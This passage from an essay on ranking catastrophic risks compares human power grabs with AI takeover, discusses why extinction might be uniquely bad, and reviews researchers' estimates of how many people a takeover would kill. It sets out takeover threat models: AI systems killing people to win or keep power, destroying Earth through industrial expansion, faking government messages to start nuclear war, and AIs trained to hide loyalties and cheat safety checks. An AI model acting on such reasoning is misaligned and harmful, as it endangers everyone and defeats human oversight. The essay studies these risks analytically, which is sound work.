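For illustration, suppose a successful coup has a 62.5% chance of leading to permanent control, and permanent control would destroy 80% of the future's value. Then w is 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5. If the chance of such a coup is 5%, its score is 0.025. That is half the score of an equally likely AI takeover that destroys everything, and 25 times the score of the plague in the earlier example, which had a 20% chance and a w of 0.005.

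The order changes if we count deaths. Suppose the coup kills 800,000 people, or 0.01% of humanity. The expected share of humanity killed is then 0.05 × 0.0001 = 0.000005 for the coup and 0.02 for the plague, which is 4,000 times as high.

The table shows how likely a coup would have to be to score as high as a 5% chance of an AI takeover that destroys all of the future's value. All the figures are illustrative.

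| Chance that control becomes permanent | Share of value lost if it does | w | Probability of a coup needed to match the takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 0.72 | 6.9% |
| 62.5% | 80% | 0.5 | 10% |
| 62.5% | 20% | 0.125 | 40% |
| 10% | 80% | 0.08 | 62.5% |
| 1% | 80% | 0.008 | None: even a certain coup scores lower |

People who agree that future generations matter can therefore disagree widely about how to rank power concentration. Someone who thinks a coup would probably be permanent will rank it close to takeover, while someone who puts the chance of permanence at 1% will hardly worry about it.

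A figure like 62.5% may be too high, because the regime has to defeat or outlast its foreign rivals, the technology has to work, and the rulers have to want their system to last forever. If each of these has an 85% chance, given the ones before it, the chance of all three is about 61%. At 50% each, it is 12.5%.

### Would the regime really last?

Every dictatorship in history either has fallen or is still young. A regime with a 1% chance of falling each year has a 37% chance of lasting a century and about a one in 23,000 chance of lasting a thousand years. To have a 62.5% chance of lasting a million years, its yearly chance of falling would have to be about one in two million. Thorstad sets the same kind of requirement for people who expect humanity to become permanently safe.

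The best reply is that 62.5% can be the probability that the technology works as Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe, so it needn't imply a known, constant risk of the regime falling. If the technology does work, the yearly risk may be close to zero, and if it doesn't, the regime may fall within a century or two. History gives us good evidence about regimes run by humans, but little about regimes run by machines that never die, forget or rebel.

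We also have little reason to trust predictions about the next thousand years, let alone the next billion. Holden Karnofsky argued on his blog, Cold Takes, that this could be the most important century in history. In a later post about lock-in, *Weak point in "most important century"*, he admitted that his main discussion of the idea was "pretty hand-wavy" and was backed only by some informal notes by Riedel, not an in-depth technical report. The paper by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman goes a long way towards filling that gap, but nobody can test its conclusions. An unforeseen technology might make it easy to overthrow a regime that had seemed completely secure.

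Institutions can also survive while their values change. The Catholic Church has lasted nearly two thousand years, but its teaching on lending money at interest and on religious freedom has changed a great deal. A dictator who lived for centuries might change his mind too, especially if he had honest AI advisers and no enemies left to fear. To make his values permanent, he would have to deliberately prevent himself and his successors from ever changing them. Some people would do this, for example because they believed they were carrying out God's will, but it isn't obvious that most would.

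Together, these objections are a good reason to prefer a figure well below 62.5%. But none of them shows that permanent control is impossible, and I think a figure as low as 1% is hard to justify.

### What people alive today would lose

Someone who counts only people alive today can still count a dictatorship as harmful if it makes their lives worse without shortening them. If people have 40 years left on average, and life under a worldwide dictatorship is three-quarters as good as life without it, each person loses the equivalent of ten good years on average. That is as bad as killing a quarter of humanity. The plague that kills a tenth of humanity takes away an average of four years per person.

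With a 5% chance of the dictatorship and a 20% chance of the plague, the expected losses are 0.5 and 0.8 years per person. The plague still ranks first, but by a factor of 1.6 instead of 4,000. If the dictatorship covered only a country of 330 million people, the loss averaged over the world would be 0.4 years per person instead of ten, and the plague would rank far ahead.

The hard part is deciding how much worse life would be. Many people who live under dictatorships today seem to enjoy their lives. A regime could use AI to keep its subjects entertained and ignorant, and they might report being quite happy. Such a regime would do little harm if freedom matters only because it makes people happier, but the loss could be large if it is bad for people to have no say in how they are governed, even when they are content.

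Counting only harm to people alive today still leaves out what worries longtermists most, which is permanence. If everyone alive today will be dead within a century, a regime that lasts a hundred years harms them as much as one that lasts a billion. Permanence matters to them only if they might live for a very long time or if they care about later generations.

### Human rule or AI rule

Longtermists who worry about both dangers have to ask whether human or AI rulers would do less damage. In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson (2025) leans towards thinking AI rulers would be less bad, though he calls his note rough and isn't very confident in it.

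Davidson starts by comparing an average person with an average AI system. Evolution often rewarded people for being selfish when they could get away with it, and ordinary life still does. Developers try to reward AI systems only for being helpful and honest, and can monitor them much more closely than anyone can monitor a person. He thinks current AI systems are already kinder and more patient than most people.

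Neither an average person nor an average AI system would seize power, though, so the relevant comparison is between the people and the AI systems that would. Davidson thinks this comparison makes AI look worse, because we know much less about what AI systems will value, which makes very bad values more likely among them.

Suppose, for illustration, that we could score every person and every AI system on how good their values are, and that each group's scores follow a bell curve. Humans average 0, with a standard deviation (a measure of how spread out the scores are) of 1, and AI systems average 1, with a standard deviation of 3. If only those scoring below −2 would seize power, the humans who did so would average about −2.4 and the AI systems about −3.6. The AI systems that seized power would therefore have worse values than the humans who did, even though AI systems have better values on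 average.

Davidson then argues that this picture is misleading, because an AI system with kind goals might still seize power if it were willing to break rules to achieve them. A takeover would be strong evidence that developers had failed to make AI systems cooperative and obedient, but only moderate evidence that they had also failed to give them decent goals.

Someone who seizes control of the world is also more likely than most people to be a narcissist or a psychopath. Humans can be vengeful or sadistic, which Davidson thinks is less likely in an AI system. On the other hand, many cruel leaders were cruel because they needed to frighten their rivals, and someone with total control and unlimited wealth wouldn't need to.

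Davidson himself raises the strongest point against his conclusion. Developers may train future AI systems mostly on automated tasks, such as writing software or doing research, and much less on how to treat people well. The resulting systems might care mainly about finishing projects efficiently. Davidson thinks if they took over, they would probably waste large parts of the future but still create a lot of value. Whether such a future would be worth anything is a separate dispute.

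Many readers weren't persuaded by *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*. In the LessWrong discussion, one commenter said the arguments had instead made them think human rule would be better on average. Another pointed out that AI systems trained by trial and error often learn goals their trainers didn't intend. For example, a system that was supposed to spot tumours learned to spot rulers instead. The commenter expected the goals of more complex systems to be harder for people to recognise, and thought an AI takeover was much more likely than a human one to cause extinction, since almost no competent person wants everybody dead.

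The reply was that nobody has ever had enough power to show us what they would do with it. Hitler needed the cooperation of his inner circle. If he could have replaced anyone on Earth with people or machines he preferred, he might have killed more than 95% of humanity. The first commenter answered that most of what people want, including love and fear, they want from other people, so a dictator would probably keep some around. The survivors' society might also improve, which extinction would rule out.

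That answer is good if human rule might end. It is much weaker if we assume permanent control, which is the assumption that gives human rule a high w. Someone who says people could eventually escape a dictatorship should also lower their estimate of how bad it would be for the long-term future.

Another commenter thought the answer depends on how hard it is to align AI. If alignment is easy, an AI system that took over would probably have fairly good values, and Davidson would be right. If it is hard, takeover would be both more likely and worse. This seems to me the most useful way to look at the dispute, because it replaces a vague question about human nature with one that researchers can gather evidence about.

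A human takeover could also lower or raise the risk of an AI takeover. Suppose a human takeover would destroy 10% of the future's value, an AI takeover would destroy all of it, and there is a 20% chance of an AI takeover if nothing else happens. A coup that removed the risk of an AI takeover would then cut the expected loss from 20% to 10%. But a coup might well increase that risk instead, because the plotters would have to train AI systems to hide their loyalties and cheat on safety checks, and then trust them with weapons. If those systems had goals of their own, they would be well placed to take over.

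### Outcomes worse than extinction

Some futures could be worse than extinction, with a w above 1. If a sadistic or vengeful ruler could create billions of people or conscious computer programs and make them suffer, having no future at all might be better. Researchers call the risk of suffering on this scale an s-risk. One participant in the LessWrong discussion said that extinction by AI could be preferable to rule by some humans for this reason. Another participant thought almost nothing was as bad as extinction, apart from an eternity of torture.

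Even a small chance of such a future can raise w substantially. Suppose the coup with a 62.5% chance of becoming permanent would, if it did, have a 5% chance of producing a future ten times as bad as a good future is good. The loss in that case is 11, because humanity loses the good future and also gets the terrible one. In the other 95% of cases, the loss is still 0.8. The average loss is 0.05 × 11 + 0.95 × 0.8 = 1.31, which raises w from 0.5 to 0.82. If the terrible future were twenty times as bad, w would be about 1.13, and the coup would rank above an equally likely AI takeover with a w of 1.

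These numbers are little more than guesses, and people who ignore tiny probabilities of enormous losses could reject the calculation. AI systems might also cause suffering on this scale, for example by using threats to create suffering minds as leverage, which would raise the w of AI takeover too. If Davidson is right that cruelty is more likely in humans than in AI systems, people who care most about preventing suffering have a strong reason to rank human takeover first.

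### Better futures

Even without a dictator, humanity might make poor use of its future. MacAskill (2025) argues in *Introducing Better Futures* that people who want to help future generations have focused on avoiding futures with almost no value, such as extinction or a misaligned AI takeover, and should also try to make good futures better. In a Forethought post, *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, he says that if humanity survives, the future will probably be only a small fraction as good as it could have been.

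MacAskill and Trammell (2025), in *The basic case for better futures*, express this as a simple formula:

value of the future = S × F

S, or Surviving, is the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century. F, or Flourishing, is the expected value of the future if we avoid that loss. Suppose S is 0.8 and F is 0.1, where 1 is the best future possible. The expected value of the future is S times F, or 0.08. Removing every risk to survival would raise S to 1 and add 0.02. Doubling F to 0.2 would add 0.08, four times as much.

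That doesn't mean work on flourishing does four times as much good. MacAskill thinks flourishing is the bigger problem and fewer people work on it, but it is probably harder to make progress on. He concludes that the two kinds of work are roughly equally important.

A mild but permanent dictatorship would lower F, while one that destroyed nearly everything of value would count as a failure to survive. Suppose that, among the futures in which humanity survives, there is a 10% chance of a permanent dictatorship that loses 80% of the value. Preventing it would raise F by about 9%. If S is 0.8, that is worth as much as raising S to 0.87, which would cut the risk to survival by about a third.

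But the same argument could make a dictatorship matter less. If free societies are likely to waste most of the future, a dictator's future might be only slightly worse. The share of value lost might then be 20% instead of 80%, which would reduce w in the illustration from 0.5 to 0.125. Anyone who accepts MacAskill's pessimism about ordinary futures has to explain why a dictator would do much worse.

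MacAskill's pessimism depends on ethical views as well as predictions. If the best future contains vast numbers of people or digital minds living far better lives than anyone does now, a world of ten billion free, healthy and happy people achieves only a tiny fraction of what is possible. Someone who thinks such a world is about as good as a future can be would set F close to 1, and would then see more value in preventing extinction than in improving a future that was already good.

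*Thoughts on William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* calls MacAskill's central argument surprisingly robust but criticizes the series for speculating too much about how the future will go. This criticism applies more strongly to some of his proposals than to others. The series covers AI rights, the governance of space and better collective decision-making, and it is very hard to predict what any of these would change in a thousand years. Preventing a coup is a more definite goal, and people who care only about the next few decades also have good reasons to support it.

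## Reasons to treat extinction as special without counting future people's welfare

Unlike a permanent dictatorship, extinction would leave no human beings alive. Many people think this difference matters a great deal, including some who deny that adding happy lives makes the world better.

*If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025) describes three positions on human extinction caused by AI. People with equivalence views think extinction is exactly as bad as the deaths and suffering that bring it about. Pro-extinctionists think it would be better if humanity ended. People with further-loss views think extinction involves some loss beyond the deaths. The total view is one further-loss view, but others don't add up anybody's future happiness.

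In the ranking rule, a further loss works like an extra weight, e, on top of the death share:

loss = d + e if no humans are left, and d otherwise

Let e be the extra weight given to the end of humanity, on a scale where the deaths of everyone alive count as 1. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 1% chance of a takeover that kills everyone and a 20% chance of a plague that kills a tenth of humanity. Counting deaths alone, the plague is the greater risk, with an expected toll of 2% of humanity against 1% for the takeover. The takeover ranks higher if e is greater than 1, which means that the end of humanity adds more harm than the deaths themselves.

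### Our projects and the people who come after us

In *The Afterlife* (2012), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler asks you to imagine that you will live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after your death. Almost everyone would think this mattered, even though they wouldn't be there to see it. By "afterlife" Scheffler means that other people go on living after we die, and he argues that the value we find in much of what we do depends on it. A cancer researcher may find the work worthwhile even knowing that a cure is decades away, but it might seem pointless if the cure could never help more than a few people for a few years. Reforming institutions, protecting the environment and having children would also lose much of their appeal.

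Some of the horror of extinction comes from the early deaths of people we love. To set these deaths aside, Scheffler uses P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which nobody has had a baby for 25 years. Everyone can live to old age, but they are the last generation. James describes an apathy that spreads even to sex, music and food. Scheffler assumes only that people in such a world would lose confidence in the value of many of their activities, and he calls this the "afterlife conjecture".

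He points out that we all know everyone now alive will die, yet nobody treats this as an emergency. If we would treat the absence of successors as a catastrophe, he concludes, then in some ways the existence of future strangers matters more to us than our own survival. One reply is that people would only be worried about having nobody to look after them in old age. He answers that the prospect of having no successors would be just as terrible if robots could provide the care.

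In *Valuing the "Afterlife"*, Hiller (2023) objects that in James's story the present generation dies and no new one replaces it. The combination is catastrophic, so we can't infer from our reaction which half is worse. This is a good objection to the claim that strangers matter more to us than our own survival, but it doesn't undermine the afterlife conjecture. Harry Frankfurt, who commented on the lectures, doubted the conjecture itself. He thought people would keep doing whatever they value for its own sake, which might include painting and music.

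If Scheffler is even partly right, someone who counts only people alive today has a reason beyond the deaths to fear extinction. Suppose universal infertility made the rest of everyone's life half as good. People with 40 years left would each lose the equivalent of 20 good years. Their combined loss would be as bad as killing half of humanity, although d would be zero.

The loss Scheffler describes falls on people who know that the end is coming, which makes his argument harder to apply to AI takeover. If AI systems killed everyone in an afternoon, nobody would be left to despair. But Scheffler also suggests that the value of our activities may depend on whether people will actually live on after us, whatever we believe. He notes that we wouldn't be satisfied with a drug that made us falsely believe they will. On this claim, a sudden extinction would make a cancer researcher's life's work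 less worthwhile even if she never found out. However, he says that his conjecture directly supports only a claim about our attitudes, and that we might be wrong to think our activities had lost their value. He thinks such a mistake is unlikely for cancer research and is less certain about intellectual work.

Scheffler's argument leaves unclear how bad it would be for AI to replace us. He suggests in a footnote that a new species of nonhuman persons might help console us for the end of our own, depending on what they were like and how their history was connected to ours, but he doubts that this would seem just as good. The philosopher John Danaher is more hopeful. He argues that "artificial offspring", such as robots with a mix of human and nonhuman qualities, could provide a collective afterlife and make our lives more meaningful.

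A dictatorship would threaten fewer projects than extinction would. A cancer researcher could still expect her work to save lives, though a lifelong campaigner for democracy could not expect to succeed, and many religious or national traditions might disappear. Scheffler thinks we hope later generations will share our most important values, but that human survival matters to us even though those values will change in ways we wouldn't welcome.

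### Humanity as something worth preserving

Billions of people will die, many of them horribly, even if humanity survives. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen suggests that the key difference between these deaths and deaths in an extinction is that other people will outlive those who die, and asks why that matters.

Frick answers in *On the survival of humanity* (2017) that humanity has final value, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake. He thinks the right response to this value is to try to sustain humanity, not to make the number of happy lives as large as possible. Similarly, someone who values a great painting wants it to survive but doesn't think the world needs as many paintings as possible. Frick can therefore share Narveson's neutrality about making happy people and still object to extinction.

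Killing the last few survivors of a war would therefore be a far greater loss than the deaths alone, as Parfit thought. But Frick's view doesn't specify how large e should be. Most people wouldn't let a million people die to save the world's greatest painting, and it is hard to say how many deaths would be too many to accept for humanity's survival.

It is also unclear what has to survive. According to the paper *‘Humanity’*, most people, when pressed, don't use the word to mean simply all living humans. They seem to mean something more like an institution, which stays the same while its members change. If humanity is a biological species, it would survive a takeover that left a thousand people in a zoo. If it is a shared enterprise of making, learning and governing, that takeover would end it, and a sufficiently oppressive dictatorship might too. AI systems that carried on our science and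 art might even continue the enterprise after the last human had died.

Some philosophers think we have reason to preserve existing valuable things even if we could replace them with something better. Someone who applied this view to humanity would oppose replacing it with an AI civilisation, even one that would be happier and wiser.

### The past, our character and the universe

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord considers five reasons to prevent existential catastrophe. He thinks the greatest is the loss of humanity's future, and another is the harm to people alive at the time. The remaining three concern the past, the character of our civilisation and our place in the universe.

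The argument from the past draws on Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century politician, who described society as a partnership between the living, the dead and the unborn. We inherited knowledge, art and institutions that thousands of generations built up. The EA Forum's *Ethics of existential risk* explains that, on this view, a generation that allowed a catastrophe would fail in a duty to everyone who came before it.

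A catastrophe could destroy much of that inheritance without killing everyone. A war could leave its survivors without libraries or universities, and a dictator could rewrite history. This argument therefore gives extra weight to several kinds of catastrophe, not only extinction. It is also hard to say which wishes of the dead we are obliged to honor. Many of them wanted their empires to last forever, for example, but few people think we owe them that.

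Ord's second argument is about what he calls civilisational virtues. A person can be reckless or impatient, and he suggests that humanity as a whole can be too. He writes that if we neglect known dangers to our entire future, we show "a staggering deficiency of patience, prudence, and wisdom". He says these virtues may matter in themselves, or may just be a useful way of finding our weaknesses.

This argument judges how people behave, so it fits badly into a ranking by expected loss. Companies that rushed to release an AI system they knew might take over would be just as reckless if no takeover happened. Allowing a coup through negligence could show the same vice as allowing extinction. Someone who relied on this argument alone would rank dangers by how carelessly we were treating them.

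The third argument is that we may be the only intelligent life in the universe. In *On What Matters*, Parfit wrote that we are animals who can understand and respond to reasons, and may be the only rational beings. If so, there might never again be anyone who understands anything after our extinction.

This argument can rank misuse above AI takeover. An engineered virus that killed every human would leave no rational beings behind, but AI systems that replaced us might be able to understand and respond to reasons. Whether they would also need to be conscious depends on what makes intelligent life significant. The argument would give a dictatorship little extra weight, unless it stopped its subjects from thinking for themselves.

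These arguments may show that preventing extinction is good without showing that it should come first. The EA Forum entry makes this distinction and notes that existential risk may be harder to reduce than other problems. Longtermists can accept that and still put extinction first, because they think the stakes are so much greater. Someone who relies on duties to the past needs to explain why those duties outweigh, say, the claims of children dying of malaria.

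### What people say when asked

Hiller recommended turning to social science. Schubert and colleagues ran experiments in which people compared no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills 100%. The researchers used 80% instead of Parfit's 99% to make recovery more plausible. People who ranked the outcomes in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the step from no catastrophe to 80% or the step from 80% to 100% was bigger. The researchers counted those who chose the second step as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

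Randomly chosen groups answered different versions of the question. One version was about zebras, and another about people becoming sterile instead of dying. A third included a reminder to consider the long-term consequences and an explanation that humanity could have a long future if some people survived. A fourth described a very long, happy future without war or crime, which humanity would reach after recovering from a catastrophe that killed 80% of people but not after extinction.

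The table shows the percentage who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who ranked the outcomes in the expected order.

| Version | British public (1,251 people) | US public (855) | Oxford students (196) | People focused on existential risk (71) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Long-term reminder | 50% | 39% | – | – |
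| Utopian future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The reminder roughly doubled the share in both countries. But it may have changed some people's view of the facts as well as directing their attention, because it told them that survivors might recover, which the basic version left open. The researchers also asked the comparison question only of participants who gave the expected ranking, and that group was slightly smaller among people who saw the reminder. If we count all participants, the British share still rises from 19% to 39%.

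These answers give some information about the size of e. For someone who counts every death equally and expects the survivors to recover, the first step is worth 0.8 and the second 0.2 + e, so the second is bigger only if e is greater than 0.6. With eight billion people alive, that means treating the end of humanity, apart from the deaths involved, as worse than 4.8 billion deaths. On this reading, about a fifth of the public gave it that much weight without prompting, and the rest might still give it some.

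The sterilisation version resembles the world of *Children of Men*. Only 47% of British and 29% of American participants thought the step to universal sterility was bigger, and the American figure was not significantly higher than in the basic version. This is some evidence against Scheffler, although people who answer a survey question in a minute may not imagine what living in that world would be like.

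The total view doesn't seem to explain most people's concern about extinction. In a separate American sample of 183 people, 78% thought human extinction would be bad, but on average they were close to neutral on whether adding a happy person makes the world better. Those who thought adding a happy person does make the world better were only slightly more likely to think extinction would be bad.

Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, surveyed people in the United States and China. Between 66% and 70% of each sample thought extinction within the next century would be bad, and 7% to 9% thought it would be good. The reasons participants endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who died. The loss of progress fits Frick's and Ord's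 arguments, but the duty to future generations might reflect concern for future people's welfare.

When asked about extinction on its own, 63% of Americans agreed that reducing the risk should be society's highest priority. When another American sample ranked eight issues, reducing extinction risk came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, but said it would need to be 30% for prevention to become the top priority.

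In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, Coleman and colleagues first asked half of them how likely the death of a city of a million people would have to be before preventing it became the top priority. This lowered the median threshold for human extinction from 20% to 9.5% but didn't change how participants weighed extinction against other issues. People apparently don't set their priorities by multiplying probabilities by losses, so their answers are a poor basis for a precise value of e.

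### Is it speciesist?

Some utilitarians object that caring about the human species beyond its members is speciesist, meaning it discriminates by species as racists discriminate by race. If AI systems could have lives as good as ours, insisting that the future must belong to humans would ignore those systems' interests. Critics add that a species is an abstract category, and that we should care about the individuals in it.

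One reply is that most of the arguments in this section don't depend on biology. Ord's point about rational life applies to any rational being, and Scheffler allows that nonhuman persons might offer some consolation. The objection is strongest against someone who would give no weight to AI successors who shared our values and were as conscious as we are.

A second reply is that we can be partial to humanity without thinking that humans are more important, just as parents care more about their own children without believing that everyone else should. The philosopher Toby Handfield argues that the main reasons to prolong the species are partial ones, which come from the attachments and projects of the last few generations. He expects impartial reasons eventually to favour ending the species, so he thinks our descendants may face a tragic conflict between the two kinds of reason. But wanting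 your own people to survive doesn't entitle you to mistreat others, so this reply would be weak if humans could survive only by enslaving or destroying conscious AI systems.

Someone with a person-affecting view can answer that we don't harm AI successors by never creating them. This answer no longer works once conscious AI systems exist and have interests.

The critics also argue that this attachment to the species could require terrible sacrifices from people alive today. For example, it might justify delaying a cure for ageing by a century to cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point, although nearly everyone now alive would die in the meantime. The benefit of the cut in risk is 0.01 × (1 + e) and the harm of the delay is about 1, so the delay is justified only if e is greater than 99, which is equivalent to about 800 billion deaths. Someone with an e of 1 or 2 would reject the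 delay but could still rank human extinction well above a plague that killed nearly as many people.

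## How many people an AI takeover would kill

Anyone who ranks catastrophes by the deaths of people alive today needs to estimate what share of them an AI takeover would kill. Researchers who have thought hard about this share, d, disagree about whether it would be close to 0, close to 1 or somewhere in between.

Public statements often mix two separate questions, how likely a takeover is and how deadly it would be. Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Suppose that takeover is the only way AI could cause extinction. A 10% chance of extinction then implies a 40% chance of takeover if one takeover in four would kill everyone, but only a 12.5% chance if four in five would.

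Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, gives the most detailed estimate. Greenblatt guesses that a takeover would kill about 50% of people alive today on average, with about a 25% chance of extinction, meaning that every human dies within 300 years because of the takeover. He counts some people as dead even if their bodies survive, such as those whose brains an AI system rewires without their consent until they are effectively different people.

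### Death as a by-product of industry

AI systems that controlled the world might build factories, power plants and spacecraft very quickly. Greenblatt thinks this would kill everyone unless the AI systems had some reason to prevent it, because the expansion might boil the oceans or involve taking the Earth apart for materials. In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Nate Soares adds that AI could, without hating anyone, burn living things for fuel or surround the Sun with solar collectors and leave the Earth to freeze.

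Greenblatt's main reason for hope is that keeping people alive would take a tiny share of the AI systems' resources. The systems would have to slow down while they moved people into shelters, which he thinks would probably take less than a month and very likely less than a year. Distant galaxies are constantly moving out of reach, so the delay would lose the systems some resources, but he estimates the loss at well under a billionth of what they could eventually use. Scanning people's brains and running them as computer programs might take only a trillionth. So an AI system that cared only very slightly about humans could still save them, though perhaps on a ruined planet.

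Greenblatt suggests two sources for this slight concern. Training might leave AI systems with some liking for humans, because humans feature so heavily in it. Other beings might also reward AI systems for sparing us. For example, they might expect to meet aliens who would give them something in exchange for living humans. They might even trade without any contact, by working out what distant civilisations would do in return, which philosophers call acausal trade. Greenblatt guesses that trade accounts for about 60% of the chance of slight concern.

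He then works out how often concern would be enough:

- There is about an 85% chance that the AI systems would have at least a slight motive to keep humans alive.
- There is about a 20% chance that a slight motive wouldn't be enough, so it would save people about 0.85 × 0.8 = 68% of the time.
- The AI systems might care much more than slightly, which cuts the 20% to about 15% and raises the 68% to 72%.
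- They might not want to expand quickly at all, which raises it a little further, to about 75%.

That leaves a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a large fraction of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone. Adding some deaths in milder cases, Greenblatt estimates that expansion would kill about 30% of people on average.

He gives three reasons why a slight motive to protect people might fail. An AI system might care so much about the near future that it would see even a month's delay as a serious loss. Several AI systems might be racing each other, so that any one that stopped to protect people would fall behind. Or an AI system might never get round to it, as people often neglect easy tasks that are low on their list.

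### Would AI systems care even slightly?

An AI system wouldn't spare people just because doing so would take little of its energy. In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), Eliezer Yudkowsky calculates that leaving a gap in the solar collectors for Earth's sunlight would reduce an AI system's energy supply by about 4.5 ten-billionths. The same share of the billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is about $77, and Arnault doesn't give $77 to everyone who wants it. This is consistent with Greenblatt's argument, which relies on the AI having a motive to spare people as well as on the small amount of energy required.

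The disagreement is about how likely the motive is. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied to Soares that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that people would willingly spend far more on protecting the environment, helping aliens, or respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He thinks there are many ways an AI system could come to care a little about the civilisation that created it, and knows of no convincing reason to be confident that it wouldn't.

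In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares say they suspect that picking up small preferences from everything we come across is a human quirk. Even if AI systems did the same, they would have to care about humans in the right way. An AI system that liked humans might redesign them first, just as kind people might remove painful parasites from nature if they could. One that cared about all living things equally might build a paradise for nematode worms, the most numerous animals. Soares thinks making an AI system care about us even a tiny bit is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem.

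A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* raised a related objection. Somebody who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of their fruit budget on apples. Similarly, an AI system might slightly prefer the Earth to have humans on it, yet always prefer what it could do with one more galaxy. Greenblatt replied that he meant the kind of concern that leads someone to make a small sacrifice. He added that even fairly strict utilitarians probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy. His example shows that minds can have such concern, but not that training would produce it.

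In the comments, Greenblatt later raised his estimates to about a 35% chance that industrial expansion kills more than half of humanity and about a 25% chance that it causes extinction. He also gave only about a 35% chance that AI systems would care enough to spare people without getting anything in return. Someone who accepts that figure but dismisses trade with aliens would expect concern to save people only about 0.35 × 0.85 = 30% of the time, so industrial expansion would kill most people in about 70% of takeovers. Much of Greenblatt's optimism therefore depends on the trade argument, which is the hardest part to check.

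### Killing to win or keep power

A slight concern for humans wouldn't stop AI systems from killing people if that made a takeover more likely to succeed. Greenblatt guesses that if industrial expansion doesn't cause extinction, the struggle for power would kill about 25% of people on average, with a 5% chance of killing everyone. Weaker AI systems would probably kill more people, since they would have more to fear from human resistance. Failed takeover attempts could also be deadly. If there were many rogue AI systems, one of them might gain from releasing a pandemic even if the others didn't.

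Greenblatt doesn't give a higher figure partly because coups usually kill only a small fraction of a country's people. Several commenters pointed out that coup leaders want people to rule over, while AI systems might have no use for people. Greenblatt answered that killing many people early would provoke a stronger response, and that AI systems could instead build up power gradually and might want human allies in the meantime.

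After a takeover, AI systems might still see people as a threat. Soares argues that a humanity that has built one superintelligence could build another, and that killing everyone would be easier than guarding against this forever. One participant in the discussion replied that several superintelligent guards for each person would cost little more than the food and energy that keep the person alive.

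One commenter on Greenblatt's post suggested that an AI system could start a nuclear war by faking messages between governments, and then rebuild with robots. Greenblatt guessed that a large nuclear exchange would kill less than 25% of people. Scientific American reports that even if AI launched all of the more than 12,000 warheads in the world, some people would most likely survive, because humans are too numerous and too spread out. Killing everyone would require another method, such as an engineered virus.

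Christiano thinks the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover is war between AI systems. An AI system with no rivals would lose almost nothing by taking the time to protect people, but a few days could decide a war. He thought a takeover had "more like a 50% than a 99% chance" of killing billions of people. He separately estimated a 22% chance of takeover and an 11% chance that most people die because of one, which also implies that about half of takeovers would kill most people. Soares doesn't expect long wars over resources, because he thinks a single AI system could quickly gain a decisive lead. He still expects more deaths than Christiano does, because he doubts that the winner would care about us.

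### Adding up the parts

Greenblatt's third cause of death is AI systems that actively want to kill people, or to change them in ways that amount to death. Training might give them strange preferences about humans. He gives this an 8% chance of killing many people and a 4% chance of killing everyone. He thinks most AI systems would drop such preferences after reflection.

| Cause of death | Share of people killed, on average | Chance of extinction |
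|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 30% | 15% |
| Winning or keeping power | 25% | 5% |
| Hostility to humans | about 6% | 4% |
| All three | about 50% | about 25% |

Greenblatt doesn't give an average for hostility, so the 6% is a rough estimate based on his 8% chance of many deaths. The shares add up to more than 50% because some people killed by one cause would otherwise have been killed by another. As a rough check, if 70% of people survive the expansion, 75% the struggle and 94% the hostility, then 0.70 × 0.75 × 0.94 = 49% survive all three.

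The sum is less precise than it looks. If we ignore trade and use Greenblatt's later 35% for AIs caring about people without getting anything in return, the expected share killed rises from about 50% to nearly 80%. Every input is a guess about AI systems that don't exist yet, and Greenblatt calls the notes "pretty low-effort". In the discussion of Soares's post, one commenter first gave a 50% chance that a takeover would kill more than 99% of people, then lowered it to about a third, and later to about 20%. Christiano has said he might answer the same question about AI risk with 33% one day and 66% another. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) includes a description of such probabilities as "gut feeling". The similarity between Greenblatt's and Christiano's figures is weak evidence that either is right, since both men rely on the same argument that keeping people alive would take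 few of an AI's resources.

### Almost nobody or almost everybody

In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin (2026) argues that a takeover would probably not kill half of humanity. He expects either few deaths or nearly total extermination, for several reasons:

- People wouldn't let industry kill them by accident. If the oceans were about to boil, they would fight back, and they would either defeat the AI systems early or give them a reason to kill everyone.
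- Armies, hospitals and power grids keep deaths low until they fail, and then deaths rise very quickly.
- Few superintelligent AI systems would be just powerful enough, and just hostile enough, to kill about half of us. Levin compares this to fatal airliner accidents, in which roughly half kill everybody on board and few kill an intermediate share.
- Today's AI systems usually defy people because they have slipped into a deluded or malicious persona, not because they have carefully weighed costs. A superintelligent AI system might also kill people irrationally, at great cost to itself.

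The comparison with airliners illustrates the idea but isn't evidence for it. Wars and plagues have often killed a large minority of a population. The point about resistance is stronger, although it matters less if the AI systems gain control before anyone notices.

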